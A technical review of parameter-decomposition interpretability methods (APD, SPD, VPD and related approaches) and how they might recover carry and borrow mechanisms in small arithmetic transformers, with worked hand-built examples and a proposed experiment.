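| Few important parts per input | Σ gᵢᵖ, averaged over tokens | Every importance could be 1, so the masks would test nothing |
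| Seldom-important parts | Σ gᵢᵖ log₂(1 + nᵢ), averaged over tokens, where nᵢ is the total of gᵢᵖ in the batch | Unrelated mechanisms could merge into one subcomponent |

The adversarial search starts from a set of masks and adjusts them step by step to increase the error. This is a harder test than random masks because a network can have thousands of unimportant pieces. Their small effects mostly cancel out under random masks, but a search can find a combination in which they all add up.

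The masks also keep the method from splitting circles the way sparse dictionaries do. Suppose a matrix copies a two-dimensional activation, such as a number's position on a circle. Two subcomponents are enough, one per dimension, but almost every input uses both. A sparser alternative has three subcomponents that read and write along directions 60° apart. The input (1, 0) lies along the first direction, so the first subcomponent alone copies it exactly. But if a mask also turns on the second, the output becomes (1.25, 0.43). With all three on and the remainder off, it becomes (1.5, 0). The three-way split therefore has a high loss, even though each subcomponent alone correctly copies inputs along its own direction.

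The last term penalizes the opposite mistake, merging unrelated mechanisms. Adding two rank-one matrices that write in the same direction gives another rank-one matrix, so two unrelated mechanisms can share a subcomponent. Suppose each matters on 100 tokens of a batch, with no overlap. The importances total 200 whether the mechanisms are merged or separate, so the fourth term is the same either way. Before averaging, the fifth is 200 × log₂ 201 ≈ 1,530 for the merged version and 200 × log₂ 101 ≈ 1,332 for the separate one, so minimizing it favours separation. Bushnaq and colleagues had seen signs of merging in some of their decompositions, where one subcomponent did two unrelated jobs depending on whether V·x was strongly positive or strongly negative.

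### From APD to VPD

Braun and colleagues introduced the approach in January 2025 with Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). Each APD component was a full set of weights for the whole network, so 100 components needed 100 times the network's memory. To decide which components an input used, APD estimated each component's effect from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes, and kept the k components with the highest estimates.

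In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) described problems with APD. Gradients are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component completely. Researchers had to choose k before they knew how many mechanisms an input used, and the results were very sensitive to this choice. APD's separate complexity penalty also shrank the components to about 90% of their correct length in simple toy models.

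Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), published in June 2025, uses rank-one subcomponents. These take far less memory and are simple by construction, so SPD needs no complexity penalty. SPD also replaces both the gradient estimates and k with learned importances. Its loss has a fidelity term, a penalty on importance, and two reconstruction terms, one with random masks on every layer and one with masks on a single layer at a time.

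SPD gave each subcomponent its own small network, which predicted the subcomponent's importance at a token from only the number V·x at that token. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, pointed out that this network cannot distinguish two occurrences of a word if both produce the same activation. For example, in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" probably matters more for predicting what follows "manager". They added a small attention layer so that the importances could depend on other tokens.

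Bushnaq and colleagues published VPD in May 2026. It added adversarial masks, because random ones rarely test the worst combinations, and the penalty on frequent importance, because subcomponents were merging. It also made the remainder a piece that the masks can remove, and it predicted the importances with a larger network.

### Toy models with known mechanisms

The simplest test is a network that compresses five features into two numbers and rebuilds them. Each column of its weight matrix encodes one feature, and the network uses a column only when that feature is present, so the correct decomposition has one subcomponent per column. SPD could use up to 20 subcomponents and used five. Their directions matched the columns almost exactly (cosine similarity 1.000), and their lengths were within about 1% of the columns' lengths. SPD did equally well with 40 features in 10 dimensions.

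The SPD researchers then inserted a matrix that copies its two-dimensional input, as in the example of the three directions. SPD found the correct seven subcomponents, two for this matrix and one for each of the five columns. APD failed on this model.

A harder network computes x + ReLU(x) separately for 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so it cannot give each input its own neuron. SPD split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one per input. Each is spread over several neurons, so it would have been hard to find by studying neurons one by one. SPD split the matrix leading out of the neurons into 50 subcomponents, but every input needs nearly all of them, so they form a single mechanism. APD had divided that matrix into about 100 pieces. The researchers did not know beforehand which split was right, but they prefer SPD's because it reproduces each neuron's contribution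 more closely. Versions of the network with two or three MLP layers gave similar results, although these varied with the random starting values.

Christensen and Smith tested a two-step mechanism called an induction circuit. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences in which a marker token appears twice, the second time at the end. The network has to output the token that followed the first marker. In the first layer, that token attends to the marker before it and records that it follows a marker. In the second layer, the final marker attends to that token and copies it.

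Each layer had a query matrix and a key matrix, which determine where the head attends, and a value matrix, which determines what it copies. SPD used one subcomponent for each of these six matrices except the second layer's value matrix, where it used 11. That matrix has to transmit which of 128 tokens to copy, and this takes more than one direction. Removing position information from the first layer's queries cut the attention to the first marker from 1.0 to 0.09, which supports the two-step account. However, matching the original network's outputs did not fully determine the intermediate steps. The decomposed network gave nearly the same outputs, but its attention pattern differed noticeably in the first layer (a divergence of 0.385, against 0.002 in the second).

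### A four-block language model

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD on a four-block, 67-million-parameter transformer trained on the Pile, a large text dataset. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. Only 9,972 of these ended up in use, and the model needed about 205 of them for an average token.

Cross-entropy measures how well the pieces predict text, and is lower when a model gives the correct next token more probability. The last column of the table converts each score into a share of the original network's training. For example, 27% means the original network had the same cross-entropy after 27% of its training.

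| Pieces switched on | Cross-entropy | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks, without the remainder | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Each subcomponent in proportion to its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

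Together, the subcomponents account for nearly all of the network. Keeping only the few that VPD marks as important on each token loses more performance, roughly as much as the network gained in the last 90% of its training. That share is large partly because networks improve slowly late in training, so a small difference in cross-entropy corresponds to a lot of training computation.

The claim that the unimportant pieces can be removed in any combination holds only approximately. In the adversarial test, the divergence from the original network's predictions was 0.83 after a search of 20 steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160, by which point the masked network's predictions had little to do with the original's. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think complete robustness is desirable. Even in a good decomposition, a long enough search can presumably combine thousands of harmless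 effects into a harmful one.

The evidence against splitting is stronger. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders trained on the same network used more features whenever more were available. VPD also gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than the transcoders, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both methods on the same objectives.

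Bushnaq and colleagues also found that one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together make several attention heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced this attention, while removing any of the others changed it very little. A subcomponent can cover every head in a layer, which could be useful in addition networks where several heads bring the same carry to an answer digit. The researchers also changed the writing direction of a subcomponent that is active at the start of emoticons such as ":)" so that the network would predict the surprised face ":o" instead. The edit worked, but they had chosen an easy case, and a conventional method (training a small weight update on 947 examples) made the same change with fewer side effects.

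The number of subcomponents an explanation needs depends on how strict the test is. After the text "< u , v", the network predicts the closing bracket ">". It still does so with all but 14 subcomponents turned off, but these 14 fail completely under adversarial masks. For the same prediction two tokens earlier, the explanation that held up under adversarial masks had 162 subcomponents.

### Cost, settings and grouping

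Parameter decomposition requires so much compute that it is hard to use on large models. Each training step runs the original network, the importance network and several masked versions, plus one more run for each step of the adversarial search. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, estimate that decomposing the leading language models would require scaling up by several orders of magnitude. The importance network can also be larger than the network being decomposed. When Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied the VPD recipe to all of GPT-2 Small, their importance network was a transformer with eight blocks of width 2,048, while GPT-2 Small has twelve blocks of width 768.

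The results also depend on the weight given to each loss term. In the toy network with 50 neurons, SPD found the right mechanisms only with a middle range of penalties on importance. With a smaller penalty, several subcomponents were important for the same input. With a larger one, the importances fell well below 1, and the single mechanism in the second matrix broke into about 100 pieces. Researchers can recognise these failures in a toy model because they know roughly what to expect, but they can't check a language model this way. Cao and colleagues found that VPD's penalty was often too weak or too strong in larger models.

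Two runs of VPD on the same language model also give different subcomponents. Vigouroux and Sharkey match each subcomponent from one run with the most similar one from another, and report an average cosine similarity of 0.48 for the writing directions and 0.51 for the reading directions. Identical directions would have a similarity of 1, and two random directions in a space this large would usually be within 0.1 of zero.

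Some of this variation is harmless. Any two perpendicular directions can describe the matrix that copies two dimensions, so two runs could split it differently and both be right. In other cases, the query and key subcomponents might have drifted together, so that they still match each other but not the original network's directions. Training may also have stopped too early. The similarity score does not distinguish between these causes. Whether only one decomposition can be valid is a separate question.

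A mechanism usually includes more than one subcomponent. An MLP has two weight matrices, so even a simple rule inside it needs a piece from each, and the induction circuit spans several layers. In toy models, the subcomponents of a mechanism are easy to group because they are important on the same inputs. For language models, Bushnaq and colleagues developed a clustering method that looks for the grouping with the shortest description, but they rarely used it because most subcomponents made sense individually. Grouping subcomponents also doesn't give the full algorithm. Bushnaq and colleagues' graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but not the function that links them, such as the threshold at which a neuron switches on.

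Redundancy is also a problem. If two mechanisms can each produce the answer, a penalty on importance tends to keep one and mark the other as unneeded. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a two-layer network in which either layer could copy a number without the other, and their decomposition missed many of the duplicate pieces. Quirke and colleagues had the same difficulty with attention heads that compensated for one another.

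### Explaining only some inputs

One way to reduce the computation is to explain only the inputs of interest. Christensen and Smith applied SPD to GPT-2 Small using two sentences, one about the basketball player Kobe Bryant and one about the golfer Tiger Woods. They found 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing two that were active on parts of Bryant's name sharply reduced the probability of "basketball" and had little effect on the golf prediction.

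Training on so few inputs leaves most of each subcomponent undetermined. If no target sentence produces an activation in some direction, the subcomponent's weights in that direction never affect the loss and can take any value. Removing the subcomponent may then disrupt the network's output on unrelated text.

Vigouroux and Sharkey's targeted decomposition addresses this by adding a second stream of ordinary text. On the target inputs, a few subcomponents must reproduce the output while the adversarial search varies the remainder Δ between fully off and fully on. On ordinary text, Δ is always fully on. The importance penalty applies to both streams but not to Δ. Mechanisms that the target inputs never use therefore end up in Δ, and the subcomponents learn to interfere as little as possible with ordinary text.

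In the toy network with 100 inputs, Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted three inputs and recovered exactly the three matching mechanisms. Training took about 500 steps, compared with about 2,500 for the full decomposition. In the four-block language model, they targeted CSS, the webpage-styling language. This took about 7% of the full decomposition's computation and gave 1,638 subcomponents. A network built from these alone made predictions similar to the original's on CSS (a divergence of about 0.6) but far less similar on every other kind of text (2 or more).

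They also decomposed a 12-block transformer on two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers complete with "np" and "pd". In each of two pairs of subcomponents, they swapped the writing directions of the numpy subcomponent and the pandas subcomponent. The network then completed the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np", while its predictions on most other text barely changed. The training objective doesn't reward this result, so it is good evidence that the subcomponents are real parts of the network, although a short memorised phrase is an easy case.

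Choosing the target inputs does bring in some human knowledge. Using only addition questions, for example, would focus the method on addition, though it would not supply a definition of a carry. The choice also affects how finely the method divides the network, because two mechanisms that always occur together in the target text can merge. In the four-block model, the two prompts gave 77 subcomponents, while the full decomposition uses 1,708 on the same inputs.

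### Other ways to find structure in weights

Cao and colleagues tie each weight subcomponent to an activation feature. They train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream together with the subcomponents, and its feature i also switches subcomponent i on or off:

ŷ = Σ gᵢ(Vᵢ·x)Uᵢ, where gᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and 0 otherwise

Training minimises the error in rebuilding both the matrix's output Wx and the residual stream. The training signal comes entirely from the matrix itself, whereas VPD's comes from changes in the network's final output, which may be many layers away.

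A transcoder is a special case of this method. If we drop the residual-stream term and gate each subcomponent by its own reading direction, so that gᵢ = 1 when Vᵢ·x is positive and 0 otherwise, then gᵢ(Vᵢ·x) is ReLU(Vᵢ·x) and the formula becomes ŷ = Σ ReLU(Vᵢ·x)Uᵢ. This is a transcoder without its constant terms, trained to approximate a single matrix rather than a whole MLP block.

Cao and colleagues compared the methods on one matrix from each of three language models. A language model had to pick the odd one out of five text samples, four on which one subcomponent was active and one on which a different subcomponent was active. Chance accuracy was 20%. For Qwen3 8B, their method scored 57%, the transcoder version 60% and VPD 22%. Their method also made more precise edits. In the same model, removing the subcomponents linked to one feature affected that feature 6.7 times as selectively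 as removing random ones, compared with 0.9 times for VPD.

These results are a serious problem for using VPD on large models. But Cao and colleagues left out the terms that require the pieces to sum to the original weights and to survive removal in any combination, because adding them had mixed or negative effects on the scores. Without those terms, which exclude lookup tables and split circles, their method may produce pieces that are easier to name but less faithful to the network's own mechanisms.

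Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, don't use an importance network. They approximate a matrix as a product AB of two matrices with mostly zero entries:

minimise the average of ‖hW − hAB‖² over activations h, with at most K nonzero entries in A and B together

Each column of A, together with the matching row of B, is a rank-one piece that reads and writes only a few coordinates. For a single matrix, the method matched the accuracy of transcoders and a modified VPD using less than 1% of their data. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 matrices in GPT-2 Small, cross-entropy was 3.90. Fine-tuning the remaining nonzero values lowered it to 3.44, but they trained for better text prediction rather than agreement with the original network, so the result may compute some things differently. The objective also assumes that mechanisms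 use few coordinates. A carry stored along a direction that mixes hundreds of coordinates would need hundreds of connections, even though it is a single rank-one piece.

Another option is to train networks with sparse weights from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The smallest circuits that could do a set of simple coding tasks were about 16 times smaller in the sparse networks than in ordinary networks with similar accuracy.

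One of these circuits determines how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the earlier tokens. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the network close the list wrongly. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether single weights in such networks have clear roles. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, they removed weights one at a time, had a language model write a short rule for when each one matters, and tested the rules on new text. The rules held for 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' networks and 9.6% in another sparse network, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. Most weights in the sparse networks therefore still have no simple description of this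 kind.

Sparse training also takes more computation, which Yan and colleagues put at 100 to 1,000 times that of an ordinary network of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues have not kept their networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The method also explains a new network, not one already in use. Gao and colleagues have started to address this by training a sparse network alongside an existing one, with learned maps that translate activations between the two at every layer. Their results are preliminary, and the sparse network could still reach the same outputs in a different way, as a transcoder can.

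## Would splitting the weights recover carry and borrow?

Researchers have run APD, SPD and VPD on toy networks, an induction circuit and small language models, but as of December 2026 there seems to be no published run on a network that adds, subtracts or does modular addition. For now, the answer has to be inferred from a hand-built adder and from what researchers have found inside trained ones. In a tidy network, the VPD objective should return the carry and the borrow each as a single piece. Trained networks are harder to predict because they contain duplicate carry routes and long cascades are rare.

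### The nearest trials

The induction circuit that Christensen and Smith recovered comes closest to a known algorithm. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed a network that copies numbers but does no arithmetic.

Cao and colleagues recovered parts of a more complicated circuit in GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model has to answer "Mary", and earlier researchers had worked out which attention heads together do this. Without training on labels from that work, the decomposition produced pieces that correspond to several known steps, such as detecting a repeated name and copying a name to the output. This is an encouraging precedent, though Cao and colleagues already knew the circuit when they interpreted the pieces.

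*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) describes a method that splits each layer's activations, rather than its weights, into directions chosen to affect the output and interact with few directions in the next layer. On a modular addition transformer, these directions were more relevant to the output than those from PCA, but only about as interpretable.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tests a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary trained on several layers at once, with an added penalty that pushes each neuron to serve mainly one feature. On a modular addition transformer, the reconstruction error rose sharply once the dominant feature's share exceeded about 60% of a neuron's total. Each neuron in such a network handles at least a sine and a cosine, both of which the network needs. Subcomponents avoid this problem because each can be spread over many neurons.

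In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) found that the weight matrices of recurrent networks trained on modular addition had low rank, and that each of their parts could be matched to a frequency. But this analysis started from the idea that the network uses frequencies.

VPD might do worse on modular addition than on ordinary addition. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition*, an introduction to SPD, gives the example of a network that stores the time of day as a clock hand and rotates it to get the time three hours later. The rotation is a sum of two rank-one pieces that are always needed together, so a researcher could group them into one mechanism. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles, or ten directions, on every question. In the online discussion of VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues were unsure whether the method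 can currently separate two circuits that are both active on nearly all data. They expected the problem to be much more manageable when circuits are inactive on some inputs, unless the circuits are always used together. A carry is easier to separate than the five circles, since a random pair of digits produces one only 45% of the time.

### A hand-built carry

Here is an adder built by hand as an illustration. One activation holds a column's total s, which is the two digits plus any incoming carry and runs from 0 to 19. Two neurons read s, and the network subtracts one from the other:

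carry = ReLU(s − 9) − ReLU(s − 10)

For 5 + 4, s is 9, so both neurons output 0 and there is no carry. For 7 + 6, the neurons output 4 and 3, and the carry is 1.

The 9 and the 10 are constants added inside the neurons, not part of the weight matrix. The matrix only has to send s to both neurons, so it has rank one. A single subcomponent can read the direction that holds s and write to both neurons equally.

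To find its causal importance, we multiply this subcomponent by a mask m, which replaces s with ms. If s is 9 or less, ms is also 9 or less, so the carry is 0 whatever the mask, and the importance is 0. If s is 10 or more, the carry stays at 1 only while ms is at least 10, so the importance is 10/s. The subcomponent is therefore important exactly when there is a carry, although the objective has no term for carries.

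Suppose we split the subcomponent in two, with one piece for each neuron. When s is 11 or more, both neurons are active, and the output is 1 only if the two masks are equal. Because the masks vary independently, each piece needs an importance of 1, for a total of 2.

| Sum | s | Carry | Importance of the single piece | Total importance of the two pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 4 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
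| 6 + 4 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 + 6 | 13 | 1 | 0.77 | 2 |
| 9 + 9 | 18 | 1 | 0.56 | 2 |

With the exponent p in the importance penalty set to 1 and no incoming carry, the average penalty over all 100 pairs of digits is 0.37 for the single piece and 0.81 for the split version. Splitting by digit also gives a higher penalty than the single piece. If one piece read the 7 and another read the 6, the smallest penalty that keeps the total at 10 would be 1.5, from keeping all of the 7 and half of the 6.

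APD would have handled this network badly, because it estimated importance from gradients. For 7 + 6, a tiny change in the mask moves both neurons equally and leaves the carry at 1, so the estimate would be zero, even though fully removing the piece removes the carry. In AXRP's *41* (2025), a podcast interview, Lee Sharkey gave a similar example of an attention head that attends very strongly to one token and so hardly responds to small changes.

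The example also shows why the definition of an "active" subcomponent matters. Bushnaq and colleagues measure both causal importance and activation, which is how strongly the input lines up with the direction the subcomponent reads, multiplied by the length of its writing direction. On 5 + 4, the carry subcomponent has an importance of 0 but a strong activation, because it reads a total of 9. A researcher who looked only at activations would see that the subcomponent tracks the column's total and might never identify it as a carry.

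### A hand-built borrow

For a borrow, let d be the lower digit minus the upper digit, plus any incoming borrow. Then

borrow = ReLU(d) − ReLU(d − 1)

In the units column of 52 − 27, d is 7 − 2 = 5. The neurons output 5 and 4, so the borrow is 1. Equal digits give d = 0 and no borrow.

Both neurons again read the same direction, so one subcomponent is enough. Its importance is 0 when d is 0 or less and 1/d when d is 1 or more, because md must then stay at 1 or above. For 52 − 27 its importance is 0.2, while splitting it in two would give a total importance of 2. Over all 100 pairs of digits, total importance averages 0.19 for the single subcomponent and 0.81 for the split.

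The importance is above 0 exactly when there is a borrow, but it is often small. One test in Bushnaq and colleagues' paper switches on only the subcomponents with an importance above 0.5. With that cutoff, the piece would count as active on only 9 of the 45 digit pairs that borrow, the ones where the digits differ by 1. The same cutoff finds every carry, because 10/s is never below 10/19, or about 0.53.

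This difference comes from which quantity the network stores, not from anything deep about subtraction. If the network stored s − 9 instead of s, the carry would use the same formula as the borrow, and the importance for 7 + 6 would drop from 0.77 to 0.25. If it stored 15 − s, removing the piece would be like setting the total to 15, which carries, so the piece would be important exactly when there is *no* carry. A researcher looking for the carry should therefore use a cutoff near 0 and accept a match with either carry or no carry.

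### Cascades in a hand-built adder

The hand-built adder already includes the incoming carry in s, so its carry is the resolved one. A transformer has to work out that incoming carry from the lower columns. Quirke and colleagues' algorithm does this by marking a column as uncertain when its digits total exactly 9. Three neurons can detect this, if s now means the total of the two digits alone:

uncertain = ReLU(s − 8) − 2 ReLU(s − 9) + ReLU(s − 10)

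This is 1 when s is 9 and 0 for every other whole number. All three neurons read s, so the input matrix is again a single subcomponent, but its importance no longer matches the quantity it helps compute, because it is 1 for a total of 9 and also nonzero for every larger total. For 6 + 4, a mask of 0.9 would turn 10 into 9 and wrongly signal uncertainty. The output matrix also has one subcomponent, but that one is important only for uncertain columns, because its input is 1 when the total is 9 and 0 otherwise. Tracing the uncertain state may require looking at both matrices.

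A network could also skip the uncertain state by storing the total of several columns in one number, much like the carry potential that Wen and colleagues describe. For 55 + 48, it would store 103, and it would carry into the hundreds whenever the stored number is 100 or more. One subcomponent could then handle both the cascade in 55 + 48 and the ordinary carry in 75 + 68. Quirke and colleagues suggest that such a compressed code would explain why the activations for carry and no carry lie closer together in their larger networks. But 55 + 44 gives 99, which is only one below the threshold. VPD's masks leave many unimportant subcomponents partly on, and a little interference from them could push 99 up to 100. To prevent this, VPD might have to mark many more subcomponents as important on cascade questions.

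### What trained adders would change

Some trained networks contain something like the hand-built neurons. Kruthoff identified the neurons in the final MLP that add the carried one. He found the same arrangement in small networks that predict one token at a time, and suggestive evidence for it in three language models with 7 billion parameters each.

Duplicate carry routes are a bigger obstacle. In Quirke and colleagues' networks, several attention heads bring the resolved carry to the answer digit, where the network treats it as a yes-or-no quantity. Suppose two heads each deliver a signal of 1 and the network adds the carry whenever the total is above 0.5. On a question with a carry, we could keep half of one signal and none of the other, or a quarter of each. The importance penalty raises each importance to the power p, so the cheaper choice depends on p:

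| p | Keep half of one signal | Keep a quarter of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

With p below 1, the method would keep one carry route and mark the other as unneeded. With p above 1, it would share the importance between them. Vigouroux and Sharkey lowered p from 2 to 1 during one of their training runs, so the outcome could depend on the value of p when the pieces stopped changing.

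They also devised a test for missing duplicates. It removes the same piece from the full network and from a reduced network made only of the pieces marked as important. If the removal does much more damage in the reduced network, the full network probably contains a backup that the decomposition missed. The test exposed many of the missed duplicates in their copying network. It also gave preliminary signs of missed duplicates in the CSS decomposition, but not in the decomposition for "np" and "pd". It would be easy to run on an adder.

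Duplicate heads in the same layer may be less of a problem, because one piece can cover several heads that write the carry along the same direction. If three such heads each write a signal of 1 and the threshold is still 0.5, three separate pieces would need importances totalling 0.5, while one combined piece would need only 0.17. The objective would therefore favour the combined piece, and removing it would remove the carry. VPD could then find the kind of redundant group that Quirke and colleagues' search missed. Copies in different layers or along different directions would still be a problem.

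Splitting the weights could recover the parts shared by addition and subtraction as one mechanism or several. Suppose a network sends s − 9 to a pair of neurons on addition questions and d to the same pair on subtraction questions. One subcomponent could read both directions, because each question uses only one of them. VPD penalizes subcomponents that are frequently important, which should keep the carry and the borrow separate, while SPD lacks that penalty and might merge them.

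Splitting the weights would most likely give one group of pieces for the carry and another for both kinds of borrow, because Quirke and colleagues' six-digit network has separate carry and borrow directions. Choosing between addition and subtraction would probably take many more pieces. When they replaced the whole state that selects the operation, the network answered a subtraction question with the correct addition digit 96% of the time, but changing any single direction in that state never produced that digit.

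### Rare cascades and the choice of inputs

In the AXRP interview, the host Daniel Filan imagined decomposing a car. If the steering wheel and the speedometer are always in use together, nothing would lead the method to separate them. Sharkey agreed that finding every mechanism requires looking at all the situations in which the mechanisms differ. For an adder, those situations include cascades, and random questions contain few long ones. With batches of 256 random ten-digit questions, the deepest class would appear about once every 13 batches, or about 2,300 times among the 7.7 million questions in a run of 30,000 batches.

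The method penalizes the cascade mechanism's importance only on questions that use it, and leaving the mechanism out adds error only on those same questions, so rarity alone doesn't favor ignoring it. Rarity does reduce the number of examples from which the method can learn which pieces a cascade needs. Pieces that also handle short cascades would get much more training, since one column in ten has digits that total 9.

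One option is to use the mix of questions the network was trained on. Quirke and colleagues generated 60% of their training questions to include more rare cases. Satariyan and colleagues balanced their multiplication problems so that each number of carries, from 0 to 7, was well represented. These mixes would give VPD many more hard cases without any new decision by the person running it, but the people who designed them knew about carries.

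A researcher could use targeted decomposition to explain only cascade questions, with random sums as the ordinary data. But pieces can merge when the target data is narrow, and this risk is especially high for cascades. The digits in every column that a cascade passes through add up to 9, so a piece that detects this total would always have the same input and could merge with a piece that detects the carry from the right.

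The target set should therefore include near misses. For 555 + 448, these might be 555 + 444, where no carry starts, and 565 + 428, where the carry from the units stops at the tens column. Vigouroux and Sharkey checked whether the pieces found for two target sets separately match those found for both together. In their "np" and "pd" example, 69 of the 77 pieces from the joint run had a strong match in at least one of the separate runs. A researcher could run the same check with cascades through the tens as one target set and cascades through the hundreds as the other.

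A target set made of cascades still gives the method a lot of help. A researcher could instead target the questions that a smaller or partly trained network gets wrong. This requires the correct answers but not the concept of a carry. Quirke and colleagues similarly discovered that cascades were the difficult cases by examining their early models' mistakes.

### Adders with very few parameters

The smallest adders show that a correct network may have no lasting internal carry for a method to find. Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs a contest, with a separate category for trained networks, to build the smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 test questions.

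*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reports a design with five parameters. An AI research agent produced it in eight minutes from the contest rules, and the resulting network got all 10,010 of the contest's test sums right. It has one attention layer with two heads, whose position code repeats every 11 tokens. That period would fit ten digits plus a symbol and so line up matching columns. A gate adds the carry, but the carry arises only because the network reads the answer digits it has already written.

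The network must write the units digit first, because it has no earlier answer digits from which to work out a carry. After that, it can work out each carry from the answer so far, so it doesn't need to store carries between tokens. A method that reported a stored carry would be wrong about this network. Weight decomposition would probably show nothing useful, since there are only five numbers to split and the network uses nearly all of them for every column.

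Other tiny adders are closer to the hand-built one. *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition* describes a trained one-layer transformer that places the ten digits along an arc, each higher than the one before. Attention averages the two digits in a column, so the height of the average indicates their total. The MLP then detects whether the total is at least 10. This network is a good first test for VPD because it learned its weights, but its carry rule is already known.

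### An experiment that would settle it

Quirke and colleagues' networks are small enough to decompose with current methods. They have about 10 million parameters, while Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model with about 28 million, not counting its table of token encodings. Both groups have released their code. Quirke and colleagues have also released the trained networks, each with a file that lists which head does which job at which token position. For example, an entry might record that a particular head checks column 3 for a carry.

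A fair experiment would start with addition networks, which these researchers found least sensitive to the random seed. It would use random questions first, then the networks' own training mix, and finally cascades with near misses. Comparing the three would show how much the result depends on the choice of inputs. The experimenters should choose the settings before looking at any carries, for example by picking those that give a small error under adversarial masks and few important pieces. Sharkey said in the AXRP interview that the APD team chose the number of active components by searching for the value that recovered the known mechanisms. That was reasonable for a toy model, but here it would use the answer to tune the method.

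To score the result, the researchers would record when each subcomponent is important at each token position and compare this with the true value of every quantity in the algorithm. Questions where a column's digits total 9 are the most informative, because a subcomponent that tracks only the column's own carry would do no better than guessing on them. The researchers should choose the best match on one set of questions and measure it on another, because with thousands of subcomponents and about 20 token positions, some subcomponent will match the carry by luck.

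Two baselines would show how good a match can arise by chance. One is a network of the same shape with random weights, decomposed with the same settings. The other is Quirke and colleagues' one-layer network, which cannot resolve long cascades and so should not produce a piece for the fully resolved carry. The researchers should run the whole procedure with at least five random seeds per network and match pieces across seeds by what they do, since pieces that do the same thing can have different directions.

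The released labels would help check whether a piece is in the right place, but they are incomplete. They omit the borrow heads in the six-digit mixed network and some of the heads that deliver the result in the largest networks. A piece in an unlabelled head could therefore be a discovery instead of an error.

Finally, the researchers should test whether the network uses each matching piece. Removing the piece for the carry into the tens should change the answer to 47 + 38 from 85 to 75 and leave 41 + 38 = 79 unchanged. Removing random pieces should rarely have this effect. If duplicate routes hide it, the researchers can remove all the matching pieces at once.

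| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A piece tracks the resolved carry in most runs, and removing it lowers the right digit by one | The method recovered the carry |
| Pieces track each column's own carry, but none tracks the resolved one | The method found the local step and missed how the network handles cascades |
| The resolved carry appears only when the inputs include many cascades | The method can find it, but needs help from the choice of inputs |
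| A match appears in some runs and not in others | Duplicate routes or unstable training |
| Nothing beats the baselines, but swapping activations confirms that the network uses a carry | The method missed a real carry |

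## How do supervised searches for the carry compare with unsupervised ones?

Supervised searches have located the carry almost perfectly in a small recurrent network but have not found a convincing one in large language models. The main benchmark comparing them with sparse dictionaries provides little evidence about unsupervised discovery, because it uses carry labels to choose among the dictionary's features.

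### Distributed alignment search and interchange accuracy

Distributed alignment search (DAS) requires the researcher to specify an algorithm and a location in the network, such as the activation at one layer and token. It then searches that activation for a few directions that behave like one quantity in the algorithm, such as the carry.

Suppose the quantity is the carry into the tens. The base question is 27 + 45 = 72, which has a carry, and the source question is 31 + 12 = 43, which does not. If we give the base question the source's carry of 0, the tens digit becomes 2 + 4 + 0 = 6 and the units digit stays 2, so the answer should change from 72 to 62.

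To test this, a researcher saves the activation h at the chosen place on both questions. For a set of perpendicular directions uᵢ, each of length 1, the swap is

h_new = h_base + Σ (uᵢ · (h_source − h_base)) uᵢ

The new activation matches the source along the chosen directions and the base along every direction perpendicular to them. For example, with a single direction u = (0.6, 0.8), h_base = (5, 10) and h_source = (10, 0), the base's component along u is 11 and the source's is 6. The swap therefore moves the base by −5 along u, to (2, 6). Both neurons change, although the swap uses only one direction, so DAS can find a quantity that a network spreads over many neurons.

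The network's own weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only the directions, over thousands of pairs, to make the network more likely to give the predicted answer after the swap. Interchange accuracy is the share of new pairs on which it does so. Wrong answers are informative too:

| Answer to 27 + 45 after the swap | What the directions probably hold |
|---|---|
| 62 | The carry |
| 72 | Nothing that affects the answer |
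| 43 | The source's whole answer |
| 42 | The tens digit of the source's answer |

### The carry task in the MIB benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built a benchmark task from this test, using sums of one- and two-digit numbers. Their algorithm has one intermediate quantity, the carry from the units. The last digit of the units total gives the answer's last digit, and the two tens digits plus the carry give the rest.

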